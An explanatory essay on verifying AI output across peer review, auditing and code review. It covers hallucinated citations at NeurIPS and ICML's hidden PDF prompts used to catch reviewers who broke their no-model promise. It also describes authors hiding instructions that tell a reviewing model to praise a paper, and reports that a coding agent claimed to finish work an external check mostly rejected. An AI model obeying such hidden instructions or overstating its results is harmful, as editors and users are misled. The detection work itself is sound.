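GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI text and checking citations, scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, report at least 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned. According to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, the software searched the web and academic databases for each reference and flagged any that it could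 not find or that only partly matched a real paper. An employee then checked every flagged reference by hand. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding errors, but it published the list, so anyone can look up the references.

At least three reviewers had read each of these papers. They missed a reference whose author was "Firstname Lastname", with a note that the web address was still "to be updated".

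Reviewers may have spotted invented references in papers that NeurIPS rejected, and nobody has counted those, so their catch rate is not necessarily zero. Invented references are also too rare for a manual search to find many. If a typical paper has 50 references, GPTZero's scan covered about 240,000, of which roughly one in 2,400 was invented. A reviewer who looked up every reference in five of the accepted papers would have had about a 5% chance of finding a paper with an invented one. Software can check public references however rare the errors are, so looking them up by hand is a poor use of an expert's time.

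Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 citations by what was most obviously wrong with them.

| Ansari's category | Share | What is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total fabrication | 66% | Nothing in the reference matches a real work |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27% | Real and false details are mixed, such as a real title with the wrong authors |
| Identifier hijacking | 4% | The link works but leads to a different paper |
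| Placeholder hallucination | 2% | Template text is still in place |
| Semantic hallucination | 1% | The title suits the field, but no such paper exists |

The categories overlap. A plausible title for a nonexistent paper could as easily count as a total fabrication as a semantic hallucination, and Ansari marked 50 of the 66 total fabrications as both. He gave every citation a primary and a secondary category, which guaranteed the finding the paper presents as critical, that every citation combined more than one kind of failure. He also coded all the citations alone, partly from GPTZero's notes, so there is no second opinion on the borderline cases.

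Counting both primary and secondary categories, 33 of the 100 references had an identifier that led to a real but unrelated paper, as one of the fake citations in *Mata* did, so a working link is weak evidence that a reference is real.

Finding the same reference in someone else's paper is not enough either. An early version of another preprint had already cited one of the nonexistent works, and its authors later corrected the error. Ansari suspects that a model learned the false reference from that preprint, but an author could also have copied it by hand.

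GPTZero looked for references that do not match a real work. Its scan would have passed a real paper that contradicts the claim it is cited for, so the count of 53 papers does not measure how often references fail a support check.

### How ACL checked its accepted papers

ACL found more affected papers in 2026 and dealt with them before publication. Reviewers noticed many nonexistent references during peer review, and the organisers rejected those submissions. The organisers then checked the final versions of the accepted papers. An automated system flagged suspicious citations, and senior organisers checked each one to confirm that the cited work did not exist. According to ACL, over 100 papers that reviewers had approved contained such citations, and the conference rejected them all, by which time some authors may already have made travel plans. The ACL executive later decided that these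 papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

It makes sense to leave the tedious searching to software but have people make any accusation, since an accusation can damage a career. An obscure book or an old workshop paper may be missing from the databases, so rejecting papers based on the software's results alone would punish some honest authors. However, the human stage could not catch citations that the software wrongly passed, because no one looked at them again.

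For its 2026 conference, ICLR similarly used detectors of AI-written text to choose which submissions to examine more closely, but acted only where a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or hallucinated references. A person often cannot determine who wrote a paragraph, so requiring such evidence matters more for text detectors than for citation checkers, whose results a person can confirm by looking up the cited paper.

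ACL could have saved its reviewers some work by running the software earlier. It explains that the accepted papers no longer had to be anonymous. Confidentiality rules often stop organisers from uploading unpublished manuscripts to outside services, but Dougherty and Kiesler point out that software on the organisers' own machines can check references without exposing the paper. GPTZero's chief executive told Goldman that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions during peer review.

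Ansari would go further and give authors the results before review starts, so that they can correct their mistakes. This would clean up the published record, but reviewers would no longer see the invented references, which now show them that the authors did not check their sources. Authors who correct those references may still not have read the other papers they cite.

### Whether one invented reference should sink a paper

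In response to GPTZero's findings, the NeurIPS board told Fortune that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of language models, the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for instance, have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it for a formatted reference.

The conference's earlier rules were stricter in tone than the board's statement. In 2025, NeurIPS told authors that they must verify the "correctness, existence and appropriateness" of references that a model generates. It gave failure to do so as an example of a violation for which it could revoke a paper's publication. The board's statement is compatible with these rules, which allowed revocation but did not require it, but the statement mentions neither the verification rule nor the penalty.

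In a sarcastically titled blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues that the board asked the wrong question. Authors cite earlier work as evidence for their claims, so she argues that a conference should treat invented references like invented experimental results, regardless of how many there are, whether they were accidental, or whether the rest of the paper is sound. In her view, authors who let a model handle their citations and do not check the result either do not understand how models go wrong or do not care enough about the facts, and machine learning researchers can hardly claim not to understand.

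Hullman describes a friend who, rushing to meet a deadline, gave a model a complete and correct list of references and asked it only to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper that listed the friend as a co-author with some famous researchers. Hullman accepts that such accidents happen and does not much mind whether NeurIPS lets the 2025 authors correct their papers. She objects to the board signalling tolerance, because she thinks that tempts the next authors to take the same risk.

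The board is probably right about the results. A fake reference does not invalidate a proof, and some citations matter very little to a paper's argument. One commenter on Hullman's post gives the example of health papers that routinely cite a study to establish that a disease is bad. But Hullman is right about the authors. One search would have exposed the fake, so its presence is strong evidence that nobody checked that reference after the last edit, and a good reason to doubt the others.

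Much also depends on what counts as invented. Hullman means a reference so garbled that an ordinary reader couldn't find the intended paper in a reasonable time. GPTZero's list is broader and includes an entry with the correct title of a real paper on testing models' reasoning, but the wrong conference and some wrong authors. A reader could find that paper in seconds. The board's innocent explanation fits cases like this one well. It is less plausible for the two-thirds of citations that match nothing, although the experience of Hullman's friend shows that formatting can produce those too.

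A reasonable rule would let authors correct a garbled reference to a real paper but would reject a submission that cites a nonexistent one. The rejection need not imply that the findings are false. Authors can easily avoid it, and a conference that waits for proof that the fake reference affected the results will almost never enforce its rule. ACL has more or less adopted this position. It rejects papers for nonexistent references, whether a person or a model invented them, but lets authors resubmit. JAMA tries to prevent accidental errors by banning the use of AI to format references.

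### ICML's hidden test of its reviewers

Conferences rely on reviewers' promises as well as authors'. ICML had two policies for reviewers at its 2026 conference. Policy A banned any use of language models in reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish the review, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, or write the review. Reviewers stated their preference, and ICML assigned Policy A only to those who had chosen it or said they would accept either.

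Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how the organisers then tested compliance:

1. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each submitted paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews for the phrases.
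4. A person inspected every match, in case the reviewer had merely noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

The chance of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion, so a reviewer is very unlikely to use both phrases by coincidence. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole conference at 0.0001.

ICML found that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model had used one in 795 reviews. It deleted those reviews and removed from its pool the 51 reviewers who had used one in more than half of their reviews. Each submission names an author who must review other papers in return, and ICML rejected 497 submissions because that author had broken the agreement.

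The 795 reviews are about 1% of all reviews, but the share among reviewers who had made the promise must be higher, because ICML counted violations only under Policy A. The true number of violations is also likely to be larger, because the hidden instruction did not always work. In tests, most models followed it more than 80% of the time. The trick was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period, and a reviewer could defeat it by rewriting the text. Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless cases, where someone gives the PDF to a model and pastes the answer into the form.

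Some researchers dislike the method. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes one critic, Atito, who calls it a "poor mechanism" and thinks reviewers get too much of the blame for the wider problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, replies that it is feasible and that researchers overwhelmingly supported it. Atito may well be right about the wider problems, but without such a test ICML would have had only the reviewers' word. NeurIPS (2026) asks for similar promises in its 2026 position paper track, where authors attest that they used AI for little more than copy-editing and reviewers commit to writing their reviews without it.

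ICML did not judge the quality of the 795 flagged reviews, and some may have been accurate. A reviewer could have read the paper closely and then had a model write up the verdict. But each review came from a named expert who had accepted the rules, so the name on a review is weak evidence of how that person produced it. Some authors have tried to exploit reviewers' use of models by hiding instructions in their papers that tell a model to write a positive review, which ICLR treats as attempted collusion. The instructions don't affect a reviewer who reads the paper and writes the review personally, but if two reviewers paste the same paper into a model, the editor may receive two favourable reviews that follow the author's instructions.

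## What audit regulators require

An auditor signs an opinion on a company's accounts and must hold evidence to support it, whereas peer reviewers advise on a paper without vouching for its data. The auditor promises reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the accounts contain no misstatement large enough to matter to the people who rely on them. The auditor may therefore test part of the records and stop once the remaining risk is acceptably low.

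Auditors are used to defending partial checks, and the FRC applied the same thinking to AI in its March 2026 guidance. The FRC's press release, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes the guidance as the first from any audit regulator. The guidance codifies good practice without changing the auditing standards, so the human auditor is still accountable for the audit.

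Ramana McConnon, the FRC's head of assurance technology, says that firms most often asked the regulator how much review is appropriate and how accurate a tool has to be in testing. DataSnipper's *FRC's AI Guidance for Audit, Explained*, a software vendor's account of a talk he gave, reports that the FRC asks each firm to decide how much confidence it needs in an output, and then to choose among four kinds of safeguard to reach that level. The FRC doesn't set a fixed number for either question.

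### The four safeguards

A firm can start by designing a tool that makes fewer errors. The FRC suggests splitting a long task into steps, passing arithmetic to a calculator, and having a second model criticise the first one's work. Ordinary software can enforce fixed rules, for example by rejecting an output that cites no source or gives a figure outside a plausible range. A tool can also make the reviewer's job easier by numbering a document's passages before summarising it and citing the relevant passage number after each statement in the summary, so that the reviewer can find the source in seconds.

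The second safeguard is tool certification. The FRC assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so approval for summarising board minutes would not cover searching contracts for leases. The firm tests the tool on ordinary cases, unusual ones and cases that probe known weaknesses such as overconfidence. It usually cannot inspect a bought-in model's training data, so it has to rely on these tests more than it would for ordinary software. A firm may need to certify the tool again after a model update, or when staff report problems. Before certification is complete, the firm can give the tool to a few teams, who often carry out the whole traditional procedure in parallel.

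Some evidence suggests that firms were weak at following up. In 2025 the FRC reviewed how the six largest UK audit firms certified their automated tools, excluding generative AI. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) reports that five of the six had no performance measures for whether the tools improved audit quality. The firms tracked how often staff used the tools, typically for licensing or rollout purposes, but frequent use does not show that a tool's outputs are good.

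Staff training and internal rules come third. Auditors need to know when a tool is unsuitable, how to write a prompt for it, and which mistakes it tends to make. A firm can also limit some of these choices, for example by allowing only prompts from a tested library. The FRC wants training to cover automation bias and "strategies for avoiding it", but does not describe any. *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by the accountants' institute ICAEW, reports that Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, was disappointed to find the subject "buried in just a single paragraph". The FRC mentions automation bias in several other places, but never at length.

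The last safeguard is human review or oversight. The FRC uses *review* to mean checking a tool's final output, and *oversight* to mean stepping in while an agentic tool (one that carries out several steps by itself) is still working. For example, an auditor might have to approve the list of contracts an agentic tool has found before the tool analyses them. Oversight matters because a small error in an early step can grow as later steps build on it, and may be hard to trace from the final output.

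### Trading one safeguard for another

The FRC thinks a firm may need less extensive review if a tool "consistently produces high quality outputs in testing" and staff know how to use it properly. Conversely, McConnon said a firm can probably tolerate more errors in testing if its teams will review outputs very thoroughly.

To see why this is reasonable, suppose a tool produces 1,000 claims and gets 4% of them wrong, and reviewers catch three-quarters of the errors. Ten errors remain. A better tool that gets 1% wrong also leaves ten errors if nobody reviews its output. If ten small errors are tolerable for the purpose, the firm could defend either arrangement.

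Both calculations depend on numbers that a firm may not have. The first needs a catch rate, which few firms are likely to have measured. The second holds only if the tool performs as well on real audits as in testing, and the FRC notes that central testing gives less confidence where auditors write their own prompts. In that case more review may be appropriate. A count of errors also doesn't show how serious they are, since one wrong claim about a lawsuit that could bankrupt the company would matter more than nine wrong meeting dates.

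Adding more review is a poor remedy when people cannot reliably spot a tool's errors. The FRC gives this as one reason for a firm to control more tightly when and how staff use the tool.

The FRC also lets a firm accept a higher risk of deficient outputs if the AI procedure would still leave less audit risk than the alternatives. This is sensible, since traditional procedures miss things too. But a firm that wants to cut review time could easily persuade itself that its tool qualifies, because the FRC leaves nearly every step of the argument to professional judgement. Given the lack of performance measures in 2025, that judgement may be poorly informed.

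Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, notes that small firms don't have the teams of specialists the guidance describes and rely heavily on outside suppliers. McConnon accepts that the FRC framed the guidance too narrowly around the people who develop tools, when most firms buy theirs. By the FRC's reasoning, a small firm that can't test a product properly should compensate with more review, which makes the product less worth buying.

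### What the reviewer checks

The FRC says that a review should establish whether an output is:

- appropriate for its intended use;
- complete;
- accurate;
- internally consistent;
- consistent with the reviewer's understanding of the company.

Courts mostly ask lawyers about accuracy. The FRC's list also covers completeness, because an auditor who relies on an incomplete summary can reach the wrong opinion even if everything in the summary is true. To test completeness, the reviewer may have to form an independent view first. For example, if a tool lists the main risks in a company's accounts, the auditor may reperform that step by drawing up a separate list and comparing the two.

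The FRC expects reviewers to be able to identify the deficiencies an output might contain. General audit expertise is enough for some tools, while others need a specialist or someone who knows the relevant part of the company. A trainee could confirm that a summary quotes a contract correctly but not realise that the contract contradicts what the finance director told the audit partner last month.

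In 2025 Deloitte Australia published a report that would have failed even the simplest of these checks, because it cited academic works that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the computer system that penalises job seekers who miss their obligations. That October Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o and cut the reference list from 141 entries to 127.

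At two minutes each, looking up all 141 references would have taken less than five hours. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on welfare law, exposed the errors. He told the Associated Press that he became suspicious when he saw a book attributed to a colleague, because he had never heard of it and it was outside her field. Rudge had the kind of knowledge the FRC wants reviewers to have, but Deloitte did not need it, because looking up each reference would have exposed the same book.

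The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. This argument resembles the NeurIPS board's defence of papers with invented references, and has the same weakness. Deloitte's report was not an audit of accounts, so the FRC's guidance would not have covered it even in Britain.

### Board minutes: the auditor still reads them

Auditors read the minutes of a company's board meetings to learn about risks, such as a dispute with a supplier or a plan to sell a factory. In the first of the FRC's two worked examples, a hypothetical firm builds a tool to summarise them:

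1. The tool divides the minutes into passages and gives each one a fixed identifier.
2. It summarises each meeting separately.
3. It looks across all the meetings for themes that no single meeting would reveal.
4. It combines the results into one summary, with a citation for each part.

The firm's prompts instruct the model to include any matter whose relevance is unclear, and auditors must use these prompts unless a central team approves a change. The firm tests the tool on meeting minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and improves the prompts when it finds errors. It does not require perfect accuracy before certifying the tool.

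It can accept this because the auditor must then check the summary's completeness and accuracy "by reading the board minutes themselves". If part of the summary conflicts with what the auditor already knew about the company, or affects the assessment of risk, the auditor reviews the cited passages again in more detail. The firm suggests giving this job to someone on the team who understands the company.

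An auditor who reads the summary as well as all the minutes may save little time by using the tool. The FRC does not put the objection in these words, but its explanation of the example contains two replies. One is that the tool is meant to improve the reading, by directing the auditor's attention to the most relevant parts and perhaps picking up something the auditor would have missed. For example, a remark in March and another in October may only look like a problem when someone compares them.

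Skipping the minutes might also take more work overall. The firm considered whether a more complex system could produce summaries good enough for a lighter review. It decided that current models might not be consistent enough, and that using a simple tool and reading the minutes in full was the more efficient way to get the confidence it needed.

These replies are reasonable, but they leave most of the point about time unanswered. They also depend on the auditor reading the minutes properly after seeing the summary. An auditor who already has a fluent list of the important matters may skim the rest of the minutes, which is where any omissions would be. A firm could reduce this danger by having the auditor read the minutes first and use the summary as a second opinion, but the FRC does not specify an order. The argument about consistency will also weaken as models improve. McConnon himself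 expects that the amount of review could be very different within a few years.

### Contracts: nobody checks each result

A company can have thousands of contracts, so auditors checking whether it has recorded its revenue correctly usually test a sample. In the FRC's second example, a tool helps choose the sample. A model searches every contract for signs of risk, such as refund clauses or payments that depend on a future event. A separate component turns the findings into a score, and the auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

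The review here is much lighter than for the minutes. The auditor considers only whether the results as a whole fit the company, without checking the tool's score for each contract. For example, if a builder has many long-term projects and the tool selects none of them, something has probably gone wrong. The tool also sends the auditor a question when the model's classification of a clause is uncertain.

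Because individual results get so little review, the firm has to rely more on certification. It tests the model on each prompt separately, then tests the whole tool on a varied set of contracts, including some ambiguous ones to see whether the tool flags them for help. The FRC reasons that performance in testing is a good guide to real performance because, by default, no person checks each contract and improves on the tool's results.

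Most of the remaining risk lies in the contracts that the tool doesn't select. Suppose 100 of a company's 2,000 contracts are risky, and the tool selects 150 contracts, including 90 of the risky ones. The auditor will spend some time testing the other 60 and find them harmless. Nobody will test the 10 risky contracts that scored too low. The firm can lower the score threshold to catch more of them, but then the auditor has more contracts to test.

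The FRC also expects auditors to watch for signs that the tool has misjudged the contracts it left out. *AI in audit* (FRC, 2025) illustrates this with journal entries, the individual records in a company's books. A tool flags some entries because their amounts are unusual for entries with that description. The amounts turn out to be correct, so the audit team suspects that the *other* entries with that description are the odd ones, and finds that they are genuine transactions with the wrong description. Auditors can catch a tool's mistake this way only if it affects something they test. If a model fails to recognise an unusually worded refund clause, the contracts it selects may show no sign of the error.

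In both examples, the auditor reads about as much as under the traditional method, which was to read all the minutes and a sample of the contracts. The firm uses AI mainly to direct the auditor's attention, so neither example shows when an auditor could safely read less.

### Some evidence about everything, or better evidence about a sample

An AI tool can look at every transaction rather than a sample, but the FRC warns that the evidence about each one may be less conclusive than traditional audit work would provide.

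Suppose 20 of a company's 10,000 purchase invoices are fake bills from one supplier. An auditor who picks 60 invoices at random and traces each to a delivery record and a bank payment will know a lot about those 60, but has only about an 11% chance of picking even one of the fakes. A tool that compares all 10,000 invoices with scanned purchase orders could flag that the supplier's bills are all round numbers with no matching order. If someone forged the orders too, the tool could miss the fraud entirely, whereas an auditor who asked the warehouse about one of the supposed deliveries might uncover it.

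Checking everything helps most with problems that are rare and leave a pattern in the data, while detailed work on a sample is better for problems that are common or that show up only when someone looks outside the company's own documents. The FRC says that comparing the two kinds of evidence numerically may be impossible. An AI procedure does not have to be as persuasive as the one it replaces, provided that the firm does not overstate how persuasive it is and the audit as a whole still meets the standards. Combining the methods often makes sense, as in the contracts example, where a tool scans everything and a person tests what it selects.

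Automated testing is becoming ordinary practice in audits. George Botic, then acting chair of the PCAOB, and board member Christina Ho described firms testing every journal entry, according to the law firm King & Spalding. In Britain, the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) notes that software which scores transactions or matches them to documents is increasingly common.

### The United States

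The PCAOB has no equivalent of the FRC's guidance. Its nearest statement is a staff paper, *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (July 2024), which gives the views of staff and is not a rule. It states that supervisors who review AI-assisted work should apply "the same level of diligence" as they would to other work. The accounting news site Going Concern quotes this sentence and attributes it to the PCAOB. However, the paper reports on conversations with audit firms, so the sentence may describe what the firms expect of their own supervisors.

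"The same diligence" could describe the reviewer's effort or the result of the review, but it makes more sense as a standard for the result. When a junior auditor writes a memo about a contract, the supervisor can normally assume that the junior has read the contract, and can ask about it. If a model drafted the memo, perhaps nobody has read the contract. A supervisor who spends half an hour reading each memo has much less assurance about the AI draft, so that draft will often need more checking. The FRC's approach handles this better because it ties the amount of review to the risk that remains after the other safeguards.

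The PCAOB has also amended its standards on technology-assisted analysis for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (Federal Register, 2024). Most companies use the calendar year, so auditors will sign most of the first audits under these amendments in early 2027. The amendments clarify, for example, how auditors should evaluate the reliability of outside information that the audited company passes on electronically. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, says the amendments do not deal specifically with AI or with how firms govern their tools. It adds that there is no formal safe harbor, meaning no set of steps that would protect a firm from criticism, and that firms assume the older standards permit AI if they validate it properly.

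In a November 2025 speech, Ho said that the board had fallen behind on AI and that firms needed clear guidance on validating it, documenting its use and controlling quality (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). Firms still lacked that guidance a year later. The announcements in the PCAOB's *All Academics Updates* from July to November 10, 2026 include amendments to its quality-control standard and a new standard-setting agenda, but no standard on AI. *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reports that the current chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job.

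The newest American guidance is a practice aid issued in October 2026 by the American Institute of CPAs, a professional body. It covers both companies' use of AI in their accounts and auditors' use of it in their work. The institute warns that AI can distort evidence and judgements unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and scepticism (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). A practice aid advises auditors but, unlike a standard, does not bind them.

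### What goes on file

The FRC's 2025 guidance divides the records between the audit file, which covers one client, and a central file at the firm. The central file explains how the firm chose, built and tested the tool, when staff should use it, and what training they get. If a team uses AI to carry out an audit procedure, the audit file would normally include:

- what the tool does and what the team used it for;
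- the version, unless the software blocks all but the latest approved one;
- the data and prompts that the team put in, and any settings it changed;
- why the tool suited this audit, including how the team made sure the input data was complete and accurate;
- evidence that the firm had approved the tool, unless the approval covers every audit;
- how the team used the output to reach a conclusion or plan further work.

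For the board minutes, this means recording that the auditor used an AI tool to focus the reading, what further work the summary led to, and what the auditor concluded. The more a team adapts a tool to one audit, the more it should record in that audit's file. The team may not need to record its use of a tool that only drafts documents or answers questions about the firm's methods, unless an experienced auditor would need that record to understand the basis for the audit report.

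A team may also need less documentation about the tool if it checks *all* of the tool's outputs against the cited sources. If an auditor has confirmed every statement about a company's market in the original documents, it hardly matters whether a model or a trainee found them. But these checks would not show whether the tool had left out something relevant.

It is too early to know how well firms follow any of this. The FRC saw only limited use of generative AI in the audits it inspected in the year to July 2026. DataSnipper reports that inspections lag by about a year, and that most early use was in general office tasks rather than audit procedures. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI in audits. McConnon said the review would cover the top eight firms and take place later in 2026, and in July the FRC still described it as future work. The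 FRC intends to publish examples of good practice, but the announced scope does not mention measuring how many errors the firms' reviewers catch.

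## What code reviewers check

A programmer who reviews code can run it and see what it does, which nobody can do with a legal brief or a summary of board minutes. Software can therefore do much of the routine checking before a person looks at a change. A team can also accept code nobody has read, as long as it passes its tests. Accepting unread code has become tempting because AI systems can write more code in a day than a person could read in months.

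### The steps of a review

Suppose an online shop has a bug that lets customers apply the same discount code twice. A programmer has a model write a fix and submits it as a *pull request*, a proposal to merge changes into the shared code. The reviewer sees a *diff*, which shows the lines the change adds and removes.

The reviewer first has to find out what the change is for. Suppose a pull request stops a shop's customers from using a discount code twice. Software can check that the pull request links to a bug report, but only someone who knows the shop can tell whether the fix is what the shop wants. Wholesale customers, for example, may be meant to use a discount code twice, even though the bug report doesn't mention them.

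The reviewer then reads the changed lines. Compilers and style checkers catch misspelled names, mismatched data types and untidy formatting, so the reviewer can concentrate on the logic. The reviewer also has to check code outside the diff, because the change can break it. The shop's refund page, for example, might rely on the old way of storing discounts.

Most projects run their tests automatically on every pull request. For example, a test might apply a discount code twice and check that the price falls only once. The reviewer must check whether the tests cover the behaviour that matters and whether the change has weakened any of them. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that a run can look successful even if the tests never exercised the relevant behaviour. A model's output saying that the work is finished is even weaker evidence. Jarmak reports an evaluation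 of four models on 50 tasks in which one model submitted work in every trial, but an external check accepted only 44% of it.

Checking edge cases and security requires both software and a person who reads the code. Software can test a program with millions of random inputs (*fuzzing*) and scan for known insecure patterns. It is less likely to detect that a customer could change the discount by editing the web request, because that is a flaw only if customers aren't allowed to set their own discounts.

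Finally, someone who did not write the change approves it. Software can block the merge until this happens. Jarmak distinguishes such a gate from an advisory review, where a change can still go ahead after a reviewer rejects it. But a gate can only confirm that somebody clicked the approve button. AI also makes it less obvious who the author is. The programmer who prompted the model may feel like the reviewer of its code, but if that programmer also approves the change, no second person has looked at it. It is safer to treat whoever submits the code as its author.

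| Step | What software does | What needs a reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Checks for a linked bug report | Whether this is the right change |
| Changed lines | Checks syntax, data types and style | Logic, design and effects on other code |
| Tests | Runs them and reports failures | Whether they test the right behaviour |
| Edge cases and security | Fuzzes inputs and scans for known flaws | Who should be allowed to do what |
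| Approval | Blocks the merge until someone approves | The decision to accept |

Uber uses this division of labour to delete old code. InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026) describes a system that has removed over 16,000 stale feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. AI agents and conventional tools make each change, and a separate system validates it before the team that owns the code reviews it. By then, most mechanical errors should be gone, and the main question left is whether the team still needs the flag.

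### What open projects require of contributors

Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so they have had to decide what a contributor must do before asking a volunteer to review an AI-written change.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code, comply with the licence, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". AI agents must not add the "Signed-off-by" line that every patch needs. This line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that the submitter has the right to contribute the code. It does not certify that the code works. A separate "Reviewed-by" line records that someone has reviewed the code technically, though the reviewer gives no guarantee.

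The document calls for review but does not mention understanding every line. However, the kernel's companion guidelines on tool-generated content let a maintainer (someone who decides what goes into a part of the project) ask submitters to explain a change, to make sure the submitters fully understand how it works. Under the more specific rules for AI-assisted bug fixes, the assistant must try to write a program that triggers any nontrivial bug. It must then build the fix, verify that it works, and state plainly anything it could not test. It must never send anything itself. The stated reason is that maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes".

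It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the kernel's AI policy to the 2025 Maintainers Summit, where developers agreed that a human must answer for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. They have since disagreed about disclosure. The first version of the rules had contributors name the model in an "Assisted-by" line. In July 2026 Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave companies free advertising and reviewers little information. Another patch that month, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, proposed dropping the line altogether. The November 2026 version of the rules has no section on attribution, so the requirement may be gone.

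For example, Brauner's patch has his own sign-off, "Reviewed-by" lines from three other developers, and the sign-off of Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation and accepted the patch.

LLVM, a collection of compiler tools behind languages such as Rust and Swift, adopted its AI policy in January 2026. Contributors must read and review everything a model generates before they ask anyone else to look at it, and should be able to answer questions about it. LLVM treats contributors as the authors and holds them fully accountable. It bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval. LLVM has no equivalent of the kernel's sign-off line, so the contributor's name on the change and another developer's approval serve the same purpose.

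The QEMU project, whose software lets one kind of computer imitate another, went further in June 2025 and declined all contributions it believed contained AI-generated code. QEMU uses the same certificate of origin as the kernel. Its developers doubted that anyone could honestly sign it for a model's output while the copyright position was unclear, and reading the code more carefully would not have resolved that doubt.

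| Project | Must read all the AI-written code? | Must understand every line? | Who signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linux kernel | Yes | Implied, as maintainers may ask for an explanation | The submitter, then the maintainers who pass the patch on |
| LLVM | Yes | Implied, as contributors should be able to answer questions | No sign-off line, but the contributor is the author |
| QEMU (2025 rule) | Not applicable | Not applicable | Nobody, because the project declines AI-generated code |

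### How fast people can read code

The rule that contributors must read everything limits how much they can submit. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal inspection, in which about four people went through a program together at roughly 100 to 150 lines an hour. Ten years later he reported that inspections had found 82% of the known errors in one commercial program and 93% in another. But both programs had only a few thousand lines, and the percentages exclude errors that nobody found.

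The usual modern figure for review speed comes from Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), which analyses about 2,500 reviews at the network equipment company Cisco. When reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Cohen's company sells code review software. The study was observational, so some fast reviews may have found few defects because the code was simple and had few to find. Still, the result fits common sense, and many teams treat about 400 lines an hour as the upper limit for careful reading.

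A reviewer who reads about 400 lines of code an hour and does nothing else needs an eight-hour day to read 3,200 lines, which a model can write in a few minutes.

### What happens to AI-written changes in review

Reviewers accept most AI-written pull requests. Microsoft let GitHub's Copilot coding agent work on the core of .NET, its main programming platform. Over ten months the agent opened 878 pull requests, and the team merged 535 (61%). *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code, another coding agent, in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 84% of these, and a little over half of the merged ones needed no further changes. Developers may have discarded the worst attempts before submitting, which would explain part of the higher rate.

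Merge rate is an imperfect measure of quality because it counts a change as a success even if the reviewer missed a bug in it. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) cites an industry survey in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code, yet fewer than half consistently verified it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with maintainers' judgments in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects, and a model's patch passes if the project's tests pass. METR had four maintainers from three of those projects review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches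 broke other code or didn't solve the problem, while others worked but fell short of the project's standards.

The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had actually merged, so their judgment is an imperfect standard, but METR's estimate of one half already adjusts for this. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to review comments. They date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current models may well do better. But the problem METR found does not depend on a particular model, because a project's tests check only some of what its maintainers want, and a patch can pass them all without meeting the other requirements.

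### The Bun port: what one engineer checked

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner merged a change far too large for anyone to read. Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. He wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rules out many of the memory errors that kept crashing Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised up to 64 copies of Claude that did the work in 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he had reasons to present the result favourably, but he is unusually open about what went wrong.

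Reading the original program at 400 lines an hour would take about 1,340 hours, or eight months of full-time work. The change Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,520 hours at the same rate. Even if he had read day and night for all 11 days, he would have read only about a tenth of the added lines.

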